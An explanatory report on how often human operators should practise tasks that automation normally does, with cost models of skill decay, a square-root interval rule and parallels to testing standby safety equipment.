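# How Often to Practice a Task That Automation Normally Performs

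## The quantities behind a practice schedule

When a machine does a job and a person stays on hand in case it fails, the person gradually loses the ability to do the job. Practice restores that ability. Deciding how often the person should practice is a scheduling problem, similar to deciding how often to service a pump or test an emergency generator. The answer depends on the resources a practice session takes, how often the machine fails, how fast the skill fades, how long relearning takes, and how much worse a failure is when the person taking over is out of practice.

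A control system at a chemical plant might hold temperatures, flows and pressures at their targets but fail about once in ten years, leaving an operator to steady the process by hand. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what is likely to happen if the operator has only monitored the system in the years between failures. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few actions and let the output settle smoothly, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. The finer parts of the skill, how hard to push a control and when, are especially prone to fade, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now perform like a beginner. The process is also probably already behaving abnormally when the operator takes over, so controlling it takes more skill than usual.

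Two policies need no calculation, but both are wasteful. The plant could have the operator always run the process by hand, which would keep the skill fresh but lose the benefit of the automation. Or it could skip practice altogether and end up paying for a backup operator who can't take over when needed. Bainbridge suggested something in between, either a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, where that is plainly impractical, practice on a simulator.

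### Where the question came from

*The Doing* (Gawron, 2019) reviews skill-retention research going back to laboratory experiments of the 1940s. It describes the problem as especially common in the military, where a soldier may go a whole career without performing some tasks for real, and in automated systems, whose operators may rarely if ever need their manual skills.

Bodilly, Fernandez and colleagues (1986) gave an early statement of the scheduling problem in *Individual Ready Reserve Skill Retention and Refresher Training Options*. They studied the Individual Ready Reserve, a pool of people who had mostly finished active duty in the US armed forces but whom the services could still call up. Fewer than 5 percent of its enlisted members were getting any refresher training. The services could leave a skill alone if it faded slowly, refresh it periodically if they needed it the moment they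 mobilized, or retrain people at mobilization if there was time. For the periodic option, the first question the report listed was how often to refresh. Bodilly and colleagues named most of the quantities needed to set the interval (rate of decay, time to refresh, cost, minimum acceptable proficiency) but offered no formula for it, and they found that the services lacked good data on decay and cost.

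Similar worries arose in hospital emergency rooms, cockpits and nuclear control rooms. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries*, note that periodic refreshers are mandatory in aviation, nuclear power and shipping but not in some other hazardous industries. Cybersecurity is a newer reason to practice. *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, urges operators of industrial equipment to practice running it manually so that they can restore operations quickly after an attack. Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026 that the agency's newer guidance also asks them to rehearse switching to manual control.

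AI has revived the question because it is taking over work that used to keep people in practice. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, give the example of Google, where AI now generates about three-quarters of new code and engineers approve it. When the AI gets something wrong or goes down, an engineer has to do the work unaided. In their model, as in the plant, keeping a worker involved lowers output today but preserves skill for later. There is some evidence that relying on AI erodes skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of procedures before AI assistance was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so it can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients.

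### What counts as practice

Four activities tend to go under the name of "training", and a schedule for one of them is no schedule for the others.

Practice means performing a task again, for real or in simulation, to restore a faded skill. It can't replace the initial training that creates the skill, as the April 2018 explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, shows. The explosion happened while a crew was shutting down a gasoline-making unit for maintenance, a job done about once every five years. Operators moved to their next post every two or three years, so a person could easily pass through a post without seeing a shutdown. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2022) found that neither the operator at the control board nor the acting head operator had shut the unit down for maintenance before. The refinery had no simulator, and its three-week course barely covered shutdowns.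 Its policy required refresher training at least every three years, but the crew had never acquired the shutdown skill that such training would refresh.

A test measures a person's skill but can also refresh it, though less effectively than practice, at least over gaps of a week. Some scheduling models assume that a test leaves the skill unchanged. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated wastewater plant. A week later, some practiced the start-up again, some took a skill test, some rehearsed the steps on paper or in their heads, and a control group did nothing. After another week, everyone had to start the plant without help. The refreshers, including the test, reduced mistakes, and practice reduced them most. The same equipment is often used for both practice and testing. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear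 agency, describes control-room simulators as tools for building skill and for holding licensing examinations.

Currency rules count recent activity, and Gan and Gan give two American examples. A reactor operator keeps an active license by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter, and an airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days. Neither count measures how well anyone performed. A reactor operator could meet the shift requirement in an uneventful quarter, which is presumably why the US rules also require an annual operating test and annual practice of specified abnormal events.

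### The inputs and the output

The models use five inputs to calculate one output, the practice interval. Retained skill, the remaining quantity in the table, links the inputs to that interval. The values are invented round numbers for the chemical-plant operator example, and they stay the same throughout the report.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice interval | T | Time between two successive practice sessions of the same task by the same person | The output |
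| Session cost | c | Everything one session costs, including lost output, instructors, equipment and any risk the session itself creates | $2,000 |
| Failure rate | λ | Expected number of automation failures per year that require a person to take over | 0.1 per year |
| Decay rate | δ | Fraction of retained skill lost per year without practice, when the loss is exponential | 0.5 per year |
| Relearning time | none | Practice time needed to bring a faded skill back to a stated level | One session |
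| Unskilled-response loss | H | Extra harm when a failure meets a person with no retained skill instead of a fully practiced one | $1 million |
| Retained skill | s | Probability that the person would handle a takeover correctly, scaled so that it is 1 just after full practice | Starts at 1 and falls |

Session cost is easy to underestimate. Reactor operators at the US utility Southern Nuclear train for 18 months initially, then spend roughly one week in every five or six in the classroom and simulator for as long as they hold a license, and someone has to cover their shifts (Southern Nuclear, 2021). Practicing in a live plant saves the price of a simulator but adds a small chance that the session upsets the process, and c should include that risk too.

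H is the difference between the outcomes of an accident with and without a skilled crew. It is smaller than the accident's total cost because it excludes harm that no practice schedule could prevent. Insurance Journal's *Regulators* (2023) put the damage to the Superior refinery at about $550 million, with 36 workers injured and 2,500 residents evacuated. Poor training was one of several contributors, and some of that harm might have occurred even with a well-trained crew.

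Similarly, s is scaled relative to the operator's own performance when freshly practiced. If an operator would handle 90 percent of takeovers correctly right after practice and 45 percent now, s is 0.5.

Relearning time affects the session cost, since restoring a skill may take a morning or three days. It also determines whether practice can wait until the skill is needed. A reservist may have weeks to relearn a skill between call-up and deployment, while the plant operator may have minutes. The example assumes that one session always brings s back to 1, however long the gap before it, which is convenient but probably too generous for long gaps.

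### Failure, forgetting and expected cost

A constant failure rate means that the chance of a failure is the same every week, whatever has happened before. A plant that has run for nine years without a failure is no more likely to fail next week than one that failed last month. "Once in ten years" is therefore only an average. With λ at 0.1 per year, the chance of at least one failure in a given year is a little under 10 percent. Over ten years, the chance of no failures is about 37 percent, and the chance of two or more is about 26 percent.

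The interval matters because these failures are unpredictable. For a planned job such as the shutdown at Superior, the best time for a refresher is just before the task, according to an industry guideline quoted by the Chemical Safety Board. Nobody can schedule a refresher just before an unplanned failure, so the operator has to be reasonably ready all the time.

Under exponential decay, skill is lost at a rate proportional to how much remains, so t years after practice s equals e^(−δt). With a δ of 0.5, skill initially falls at a rate of 50 percent a year, but the loss slows as less skill remains, so the first year's loss is 39 percent. The operator in the example retains about 78 percent of the skill after six months, 61 percent after one year, 37 percent after two and 8 percent after five.

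Modelers like the exponential forgetting curve because a single number describes it, but that simplicity isn't evidence that people forget this way. *SkillChain-Gym* (2026), a simulation for testing policies that schedule production and retraining together, combines exponential forgetting with a linear gain from training, without claiming that either matches real workers. Measured forgetting varies widely with the kind of task.

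The expected cost per year is the yearly cost of practice plus the average yearly harm from lapsed skill, with the harm from each possible failure weighted by its probability. If the control system fails a year after the operator last practiced, s is 0.61 and the expected extra harm is 39 percent of $1 million, or about $390,000. If the operator never practices, s eventually falls to nearly zero and the expected loss approaches λ times H, which is $100,000 a year. Weekly practice costs $104,000 a year before counting any failures, so on these numbers it is slightly worse than never practicing. The cheapest interval is between three and four months.

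In most years nothing fails at the plant, and the money spent on practice looks wasted. A company with a hundred such plants would see about ten failures a year, so it could budget for the average. But one bad takeover might bankrupt the owner of a single plant, who therefore has good reason to want more practice than the average would justify.

Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. In an expected-cost model with everything else held fixed, however, a lower failure rate makes each practice session less valuable, so the operator should practice less. Both can be right, because frequent failures also give the operator practice, which the plant must replace with paid training when the failures stop. Keeping the operator at a given level of skill therefore costs more as automation improves.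 Whether that level is still worth the cost depends on λ and H.

### Whether practice carries over to a real failure

All of this assumes that a simulator session prepares the operator for the failure that occurs. Klostermann and colleagues distinguish temporal transfer, which is doing a familiar task after a long gap, from adaptive transfer, which is coping with a new situation. Practice addresses the first fairly directly, but its value for the second is less certain. As Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. The best a trainer can do is teach general strategies and introduce rare faults without warning.

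A 1967 study of military pilots suggests that practice may maintain skill less well than regular work does, even on familiar tasks. Gawron describes the study of 176 pilots, in which those who flew only to maintain proficiency showed more deficiencies than those with regular flying duties. Pilots who had been on proficiency flying for two years or more did worse than those who had been on it for less time. The proficiency pilots may have differed from the duty pilots in other ways, and they may simply have flown too little.

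Scheduling models usually assume that simulator skill transfers fully to real failures. If only 60 percent transfers, then even right after a practice session the plant would still face 40 percent of the loss expected from an unskilled response. That is $40,000 a year, which more frequent practice cannot remove. Each session would also prevent less loss, so a model using the 60 percent figure would schedule fewer sessions. Such a plant would probably do better to spend money on making its simulated failures more like real ones than on running the existing exercise more often.

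## The interval that minimizes expected cost

The basic textbook-style model of the practice interval combines the exponential forgetting curve with a cost formula that engineers developed for servicing machines.

Applying such formulas to people is an old idea. Barlow and Hunter (1960), in *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, worked out when to service a machine that wears with use. Roll and Naor (1964) remarked in a footnote to their own maintenance study that the same reasoning applies to manpower. Dar-Ei (2000), in *Cost Models for Optimal Training Schedules*, examined refresher courses for people whose mistakes at work could kill someone.

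### The yearly cost of a schedule

If the chemical-plant operator practices every T years and each session costs c, practice costs c/T a year.

The other cost is the harm from lapsed skill. At a time t after a session, the operator has lost a fraction 1 − e^(−δt) of the skill. Failures arrive at a rate of λ per year, and each one costs H times the fraction lost, on average. Since a failure is equally likely at any moment, what matters is the average of that fraction over the whole interval, which is 1 − (1 − e^(−δT))/(δT). The total expected cost per year is therefore

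C(T) = c/T + λH × [1 − (1 − e^(−δT))/(δT)]

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. For the plant, with c at $2,000, λ at 0.1, H at $1 million and δ at 0.5, the formula gives these yearly costs:

| Practice interval | Practice | Expected loss from lapsed skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $24,000 | $2,100 | $26,100 |
| 3 months | $8,000 | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| 108 days | $6,700 | $7,100 | $13,800 |
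| 6 months | $4,000 | $11,500 | $15,500 |
| 1 year | $2,000 | $21,300 | $23,300 |
| 2 years | $1,000 | $36,800 | $37,800 |
| Never | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Practicing every 108 days (0.30 years) minimizes the expected cost. Practicing every three or four months costs at most 2 percent more, so the plant can choose whichever suits its shift roster.

The sessions should also be evenly spaced. In *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost*, Ling and Mi (2010) used the same cost equation to study how often a computer should refresh its stored copy of a web page that changes at random times. They proved that randomly varying intervals always cost more than fixed ones with the same average length. If the plant chose each interval at random, with equal probability, from 54 to 162 days, its yearly cost would rise by only about 4 percent, which might be worthwhile for drills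 that operators can't predict.

### The exact condition

To see where 108 days comes from, suppose a session is due today and the plant considers postponing it until tomorrow. Waiting adds a day of expected loss at today's rate, λH(1 − e^(−δT)) per year. This is worthwhile while that rate is below the schedule's average yearly cost, because an extra day at a below-average cost lowers the average. Once the rate of loss reaches the average, the plant should practice. Nakagawa (1981), in *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure*, gives the equivalent result for machines: at the best interval, the average yearly cost equals the rate of expected loss at the interval's end.

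Setting the two equal and writing x for δT gives the exact condition:

1 − e^(−x)(1 + x) = cδ/(λH)

x cannot be isolated algebraically, but a spreadsheet can find it by trial and error. The right-hand side for the plant is 0.01, so x is about 0.149, and dividing by δ gives an interval of 0.297 years. At the end of that interval, the operator retains 86 percent of the skill, and the rate of expected loss is $13,800 a year, the same as the total in the table.

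On this schedule, an operator will have lost 7 percent of the skill on average when a failure occurs. With one failure every ten years, lapsed skill would therefore cause a $1 million loss about once every 140 years. More frequent practice would make such losses rarer, but each extra dollar spent on it would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

### Why a square root appears

When the interval is short, the forgetting curve is nearly a straight line and the left-hand side of the exact condition is close to x²/2. Solving for T then gives the square-root rule:

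T ≈ √(2c/(λHδ))

For the plant this comes to 0.28 years, or 103 days. Using it instead of the exact interval would cost only about $16 a year.

The square root arises because a longer interval does harm in two ways at once. Doubling the interval doubles the number of failures expected between one session and the next. It also doubles the average skill lost when one of them strikes. The expected loss per interval therefore grows with T squared, as λHδT²/2, while the session at the start of the interval costs c however long the interval is. Per year, the two costs are λHδT/2 and c/T, and their sum is smallest where they are equal. (With the true, curved forgetting function they are only nearly equal at the optimum, at $7,100 and $6,700.)

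Doubling the session cost makes the best interval 41 percent longer, since √2 is about 1.41. Doubling the failure rate, the unskilled-response loss or the decay rate makes it 29 percent shorter. Any one of those three would have to quadruple to halve the interval. If failures at a plant turn out to be twice as common as estimated, the best interval falls from 103 days to 73.

The same rule applies wherever each event has a fixed cost and losses build up steadily between events. Erlenkotter (2013), in *Ford Whitman Harris's Economical Lot Size Model*, traces the best-known version to a 1913 magazine article by Harris, an engineer, on how many parts a factory should make at once, given the cost of setting up each production run and the cost of storing the parts. The idea may have come from Lord Kelvin's 1881 rule for the thickness of electrical cables. Computer engineers also use a square root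 to decide how often a long calculation should save its progress. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, derive an interval of √(2 × average time between failures × time taken by one save). A similar rule applies to tests of standby equipment.

### When no schedule is worth paying for

The square-root rule always produces an interval, no matter how rare failures are. The exact condition sometimes has no solution. Its left-hand side starts at 0 when x is 0 and climbs toward 1 without ever reaching it. If cδ/(λH) is 1 or more, no finite interval satisfies the condition and the cheapest policy is never to practice. Rearranged, this stopping condition is

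c ≥ λH/δ

The right-hand side is the most expected harm that one session could prevent. If an operator with no skill left practices once and never again, skill rises to 1 and then fades. The total protection over all future years equals 1/δ years at full skill, or two years when δ is 0.5. Full skill prevents λH, or $100,000, of expected harm a year, so a single $2,000 session could prevent up to $200,000. It would prevent less if the operator still had some skill.

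If failures occurred once in 1,000 years, full skill would be worth only $1,000 a year, and one session could prevent at most $2,000 of expected harm, which is what the session costs.

| Average time between failures | Exact interval | Square-root rule | Yearly cost at the exact interval | Yearly cost of never practicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.30 years | 0.28 years | $13,800 | $100,000 |
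| 100 years | 1.06 years | 0.89 years | $4,100 | $10,000 |
| 500 years | 3.36 years | 2.00 years | $1,630 | $2,000 |
| 1,000 years | Never practice | 2.83 years | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The square-root rule works well enough at one failure in 100 years, where following it raises the yearly cost by about 1 percent. It is wrong at one failure in 1,000 years, because a plant that practiced every 2.83 years would pay about $1,170 a year, counting both practice and the remaining risk, while the expected loss without practice is only $1,000 a year.

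The rule errs because it assumes that forgetting continues at a constant rate forever, but nobody can lose more than all of a skill. Ling and Mi proved that a best refresh interval always exists, but they assumed that the cost of staleness grows without limit. Nakagawa's condition for machines also covers wear that levels off, and putting the forgetting curve into it gives the same stopping condition. Nakagawa's method also allows for discounting. If the plant discounts future harm at 5 percent a year, the most harm that one session could prevent falls from $200,000 to about $182,000.

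Because loss has a ceiling, faster fading of skill shortens the best interval only up to a point. With one failure every 100 years, raising δ from 0.5 to 2 shortens the interval from 1.06 years to 0.69. Raising it further to 4 lengthens the interval to 0.75 years, and at 5 the plant should stop practicing altogether. Skill then stays at a useful level so briefly after each session that the session is hardly worth holding. A plant in that position might do better to spend the money on written procedures, an automatic shutdown, or anything else that makes the takeover depend less on memory.

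### Whether rarer failures always justify less practice

In the table above, the interval lengthens as failures become rarer. This pattern depends on H staying constant, because λ appears in the exact condition only as part of the product λH. Better automation could easily change H as well as λ.

Suppose an upgrade cuts the plant's failures from one every 10 years to one every 100 years. If H stays at $1 million, the best interval grows from 108 days to 388. If H triples, the interval grows to only about 207 days. If H rises tenfold, the interval stays at 108 days, and if H rises twentyfold, it falls to about 76 days, so the operator should practice more often than before the upgrade.

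H could rise if an upgrade removes the easy faults first, leaving failures in which skill matters more. It could also rise if the company runs the process closer to its limits because it trusts the new system, or lets go of the experienced colleagues who could have rescued an out-of-practice operator. I think any of these could plausibly triple H, though a twentyfold rise would require an unusual plant.

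H can also shrink. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) reports that as automation becomes more robust, people tend to be less aware of their situation and less likely to take manual control when they need to. If even a well-practiced operator isn't watching when the automation fails, practice prevents less of the harm, so H is smaller even though the accident is just as bad. H is also smaller if no one could handle the faults that remain after the upgrade. An owner who has just cut the failure rate should therefore estimate H again before lengthening the interval.

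### Several tasks and one training budget

Most operators have more than one rarely used skill to maintain. If the budget is not a constraint, the owner can solve for each task separately. Suppose the plant's operator must also be able to shut the unit down by hand. A practice session for this costs $5,000, the need arises once in 50 years, H is $1 million and δ is 0.5. The square-root rule gives an interval of one year for the shutdown, compared with 0.28 years for manual control. Practicing both tasks costs about $12,100 a year.

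If the training department has only half that amount, the response with the lowest expected cost under the square-root approximation is to double both intervals, to 0.57 years and two years. Dropping the shutdown practice or cutting the most expensive course would have a higher expected cost.

A tight budget has the same effect as a higher price for every session. If the last dollar of budget could prevent k² dollars of expected harm, the owner should choose intervals as though each session cost k² times its actual price. By the square-root rule, every interval then grows by a factor of k. Total spending falls by the same factor, so k is the unconstrained spending divided by the budget. If the budget is half the unconstrained spending, k is 2, and one more dollar for training would prevent about $4 of expected harm. A training manager could show that figure to whoever sets the budget.

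Inventory theory has the same result. Bilkent University's *A Note on Multi-item Problem* (2020) shows that a binding budget reduces the best order size of every item by the same proportion if the cost of holding each item is proportional to its price.

Intervals should not all stretch by the same percentage when the scarce resource is something other than money. In a worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a limit on the time available to set up production runs increases the best batch sizes for a factory's three products by 76, 29 and 52 percent. Limited simulator hours could have the same effect on practice intervals. The interval for a cheap session that uses the simulator for a long time should stretch more than the interval for an expensive session that uses it briefly.

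It also fails for tasks close to the stopping condition. The surcharge applies to c for these tasks too, so a task that was barely worth practicing with ample money may not be worth practicing on a tight budget. In that case, the owner should drop the task and lengthen the intervals for the others by less.

Combining tasks in one session can save money, since the plant has to cover the operator's shift only once. But the skills must then be practiced at the same interval, even if some need practice more often than others. A joint session every few months would be better than two separate schedules only if it cost less than about $4,900, compared with $7,000 for two separate sessions.

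Labor may be the tightest constraint. In *SkillChain-Gym*, the simulated factory gives up production whenever it trains its workers. Against surprise disruptions and absences, the strongest policy tested was a lean, fixed plan of cross-training (teaching workers to do more than one job). The plan's value rose as demand approached the factory's capacity. Near capacity, a factory that waited for a disruption before training could fall too far behind to recover.

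### What the result depends on

The model has five main assumptions: each session restores the skill completely, the failure rate is constant, the owner knows the inputs, the owner cares only about average cost, and real failures are too rare to serve as practice.

The effect of incomplete restoration on the best interval depends on how sessions fall short. If every session brings skill back to only 90 percent of its full level, the best interval lengthens by about 5 percent, for the same reason as when simulator skill transfers only partly to real failures. If instead four sessions in five restore skill fully and the fifth does nothing, perhaps because it was badly run and nobody noticed, the best interval shortens by about 18 percent in the square-root approximation. Shorter intervals limit the skill lost when a failed session leaves two gaps in a row without effective practice. Nakagawa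 analyzed the equivalent fault in machine servicing. Longer gaps may also require longer sessions, in which case c rises with T and the advantage of waiting shrinks.

If the failure rate varies predictably, the practice schedule should vary with it. If failures are four times as likely in winter, the square-root rule suggests practicing about twice as often then. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* takes this approach to inspecting equipment, replacing the single interval with a frequency of checks that can change over time. Lasting failures need separate treatment because the model counts each failure as a single event. Gan and Gan compared persistent and non-persistent outages of an automated error-checker that was unavailable 20 percent of the time in both cases. Investing in human skill became worthwhile for an organization once it bore 6.1 percent of the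 harm from missed errors if outages were non-persistent, and 3.4 percent if they were persistent.

The cheapest practice interval also depends on how much of the harm the owner bears. An owner who bears only a quarter of it, with neighbors and insurers bearing the rest, minimizes their own expected cost by practicing half as often as an owner who counts all of it.

While the square-root rule holds, errors in the inputs cause proportionally smaller increases in cost. If the true λ is twice the estimate, the plant's yearly cost is about 6 percent above the minimum. If the true λ is four times the estimate, the excess is 25 percent. But estimates of λ and H for rare accidents can be wrong by much more than a factor of four. Software teams face a similar difficulty when deciding when to retrain a machine-learning model. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues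 (2025) include the need to specify a cost ratio among the things that make the decision hard.

An owner who can't safely rely on average cost, and who considers a $1 million loss four times as bad as its dollar value, can enter $4 million in the formula, which halves the interval. Another approach is to keep skill within set limits instead of minimizing average cost. *(P, p) retraining policies* examines a rule of this kind, under which a person retrains only when the probability of still having the skill has fallen almost to the lower limit.

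The assumption that real failures are rare is safe for the plant, where the chance of one in any 108-day interval is about 3 percent. The corresponding assumption in machine maintenance is Nakagawa's, that a repair leaves a broken-down machine as worn as it was before. For people, the assumption does not hold when failures are frequent and mild, because handling them is itself practice. For a fault that occurs once a month on average and has an H of only $2,000, the square-root rule gives a practice session every seven months. By then the operator would have handled about seven real faults and would hardly be out of practice. If each fault restores the skill fully, an operator who never attends a session would cause an expected loss of about $960 a year, less than half the price of one session.

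## What the testing of standby safety equipment adds

An emergency generator resembles an operator who rarely takes over. It sits idle for months and can break without anyone noticing, but it must work at once when the power fails. Engineers call such a device standby equipment, and they have been calculating how often to test it since at least the early 1960s. Tests find hidden failures, but they can also make the plant less safe. A pump may be unable to respond to an emergency while it is being tested, each start wears it a little, and a technician may forget to reopen a valve afterwards. Practice can do similar harm, which the expected-cost model does not separate from the other costs of a session.

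### How often to look for a hidden failure

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the standard model in 1963, and *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of a 2005 textbook by Nakagawa, sets it out. A device fails at a random moment, and nobody knows until the next test. Each test costs a fixed amount, and so does every hour between the failure and its discovery. Frequent tests waste money on a device that works, while rare ones can leave a dead device in place for a long time. If the device breaks at a constant rate, the cheapest interval is close to

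√(2 × cost of a test × average time to failure ÷ hourly cost of an undiscovered failure)

With a $10 test, an average life of 1,000 hours and a loss of $1 an hour, that is 141 hours. (*Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also covers devices whose failure probability nobody knows.)

For standby equipment, the expected extra harm per hour is the chance of an emergency in that hour times the extra harm if the device is dead. Putting this into the formula gives the square-root rule for practice, except that the device's failure rate, now written λ, replaces the decay rate δ. The chance that the device has broken by time t after a good test is 1 − e^(−λt). The rules match because the fraction of skill that an operator has lost follows the same curve.

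In *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, Nakagawa (1980) calculated how often to test a backup generator. In the example, a test costs $3, a repair costs $30, the generator lasts 2,000 hours on average, and the main power fails about six times a year. If having a dead generator during a power cut costs $250, and each test leaves the generator as good as new, the owner should test it every 369 hours, or about every 15 days. Lengthening the power cut from six minutes to 20 hours raises the interval only to 376 hours, presumably because earlier tests can do little about a breakdown during the cut.

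Testing is not always worthwhile. In a simpler version of the model, with a constant failure rate and instant repairs, these figures imply that the owner should never test unless having a broken generator during a power cut costs more than about $57. A generator that passes a test today may well break before the next cut, which is two months away on average. For the same reason, practice stops being worthwhile when skill fades quickly and automation failures are rare.

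### When a test takes the device out of service

In *Unavailability Modeling and Analysis of Redundant Safety Systems* (1979), Vaurio and Sciaudone of Argonne National Laboratory looked for the test interval that minimizes a device's unavailability, the fraction of time in which it could not respond to an emergency. They did not include money in the calculation.

The first model assumes that failures are random and tests take no time. The chance that the device breaks between two tests is about λT, where λ is the failure rate and T is the interval between tests. On average, it then stays broken for half the interval, so it is broken about λT/2 of the time. A shorter interval always reduces this fraction, so the best interval is zero, meaning continuous testing.

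Real tests take time. If each one puts the device out of action for τ hours, testing adds τ/T to the unavailability. The total is τ/T + λT/2, which is smallest when

T = √(2τ/λ)

If a pump breaks at a rate of 0.0001 per hour (about once in 14 months), cannot respond during a two-hour test, and takes no time to repair, the best interval between tests is √(2 × 2 ÷ 0.0001), or 200 hours.

| Test interval | Out of action for testing | Broken without anyone knowing | Total |
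|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 8.3% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| 100 hours | 2.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 200 hours | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 720 hours | 0.3% | 3.6% | 3.9% |

The longest interval in the table, one month, was typical for nuclear safety systems when Vaurio and Sciaudone wrote. Testing this pump monthly would nearly double its unavailability. If the pump could still respond during half of each test, the best interval would fall to 141 hours.

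The formula doesn't include how often emergencies happen or how much harm they do. Tests both take away and save hours of protection, so the two can be compared without putting a price on either. This would be very convenient for a practice schedule, where the failure rate and the unskilled-response loss are hard to estimate, but an operator's absence is usually a small part of the cost of practice. If the chemical-plant operator left for an eight-hour session and nobody covered the shift, the expected harm would be only about $90, compared with a session cost of $2,000.

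### When the test itself does damage

Some tests damage the equipment they are meant to check. *Risk based optimization of technical specifications for operation of nuclear power plants* (Mankamo, 1993) describes a study of neutron-measuring instruments at the San Onofre plant in California. To test them, technicians opened and closed the drawers that held the electronics, which sometimes damaged the cable connectors. This damage accounted for almost half of the effective failures in the study. Testing every 90 days instead of every month gave the lowest unavailability, but unavailability varied by only about 10 percent across intervals from one to four months.

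Tests can also disturb a running plant. Every 91 days, technicians at boiling-water reactors test the valves that shut off the main steam lines. Mankamo reports that extending the interval to 150 days would increase the total risk of core damage only slightly, because less testing would cause fewer disturbances, which would offset most of the added risk from faults that stay hidden longer.

McWilliams and Martz (1981), in *Human Error Considerations and Annunciator Effects in Determining Optimal Test Intervals*, added human mistakes to the model. Writing after the Three Mile Island accident had drawn attention to such errors, they included four:

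- A technician returns the device to service in a bad state, for example with a valve in the wrong position.
- An inspector judges a broken device to be good.
- A repair fails.
- After an alarm, nobody finds the fault.

When the device had no alarm, the best interval depended most on the chance that an inspection leaves it in a bad state. In an earlier paper, *Human error considerations in determining the optimum test interval*, McWilliams and Martz found that the interval should lengthen as this mistake becomes more likely and shorten as inspectors become more likely to miss a fault. An alarm that catches 99 percent of failures makes the best interval about four times as long.

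Testing less often causes fewer mistakes, but each one lasts longer because it stays hidden until the next test. If 1 percent of tests leave a pump disabled, the pump is disabled for that reason about 1 percent of the time, whatever the interval. Vaurio and Sciaudone's equations include this kind of mistake as a constant that barely affects the best interval. The different result in McWilliams and Martz's example probably comes from aging. Their device breaks more often as it gets older, and a repair makes it new. A device that technicians keep disabling and then repairing therefore stays relatively new and needs fewer tests.

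Practice can do both kinds of damage. Suppose each $2,000 live session at the chemical plant also has a 1 in 500 chance of upsetting the process and causing a $1 million accident. The expected harm is another $2,000 per session, which doubles the cost and lengthens the best interval from 108 days to 157. If the control system failed only once in 1,000 years, practice this dangerous would cause at least as many accidents as it could prevent.

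A simulator removes that risk. The plant could pay up to $2,000 more for each simulator session and still be better off, if the skill carried over to the real controls equally well. A cheap simulator that behaves differently from the plant might not be worth its price, because it could teach operators the wrong response.

Live practice can also teach errors. If one session in 50 leaves the operator with a habit that would ruin a takeover, and the next session corrects it, the expected loss is about $2,000 a year. Changing the practice interval barely affects this figure, because more frequent sessions teach more bad habits but correct each one sooner. The same reasoning applies to pumps that technicians leave in a bad state after a test. A better remedy is to check the operator's performance before the session ends, just as a technician should check the valve before leaving the pump.

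### Why crews should stagger practice

Many plants have two standby devices where one would be enough. Technicians can test both on the same day, or test one halfway between two tests of the other. Staggering the tests this way gives better protection for the same number of tests.

This calculation assumes that the devices fail independently and that tests take no time. At time t after its last test, each device has a chance of about λt of having failed. If technicians test both on the same day, the chance that both have failed is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. If they stagger the tests by half an interval, the chance is λt × λ(t + T/2), where t is now the time since the more recent test. Averaging this from t = 0 to T/2, when the other device is tested, gives 5(λT)²/24.

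For two pumps like the one above, each tested every 200 hours, staggering the tests cuts the average chance that neither works from about 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 12,000, a factor of 1.6. The peak chance halves, because the pumps never reach the end of their test intervals together. Mankamo gives the same factors, and larger ones for bigger groups. When any one of four devices is enough, staggering cuts the average unavailability about sixfold and the peak nearly elevenfold.

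The same arithmetic applies to people who take over from automation. Suppose the chemical plant always has two operators on duty, either of whom could handle a failure alone. If each practices once a year, the expected loss from lapsed skill is about $5,800 a year when they practice on the same day and about $3,900 when they practice six months apart.

With staggered sessions, the cheapest interval for each operator is about ten months, and the total cost for the pair is $7,600 a year. A single operator on the best schedule costs $13,800 a year. The pair is cheaper even with two sets of sessions, but only if the plant would employ the second operator anyway and the two do not make the same mistakes. If one lapse in ten affected both operators, the shared lapses alone would cost about $1,800 a year on the ten-month schedule.

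Staggering can make shared mistakes less likely. A technician who misaligns one device is likely to misalign the next if the tests are close together, and Mankamo suggests that a gap of a few days may be enough to avoid repeating the error. Similarly, two operators who train together might learn the same wrong procedure from the same instructor. If they train at different times, someone might notice the mistake before both have learned it.

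However, staggered tests need more setups, and Mankamo warns of boredom and stress among test crews and of more accidental reactor shutdowns. Operators who always practice separately also never rehearse dividing the work, so a plant that staggers individual practice probably still needs some joint exercises.

At the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, each of the first two reactors had four backup diesel generators. The staff tested each diesel weekly, usually just by starting it and every fourth time by running it under load. They thought the start tests were too frequent. After a review of records from 1981 to 1987, the proposed compromise was to test each diesel every two weeks, alternate start tests with load tests, and stagger the diesels in pairs. A large crew could similarly have pairs of operators practice together at different times and alternate short drills with full exercises.

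### Where people differ from generators

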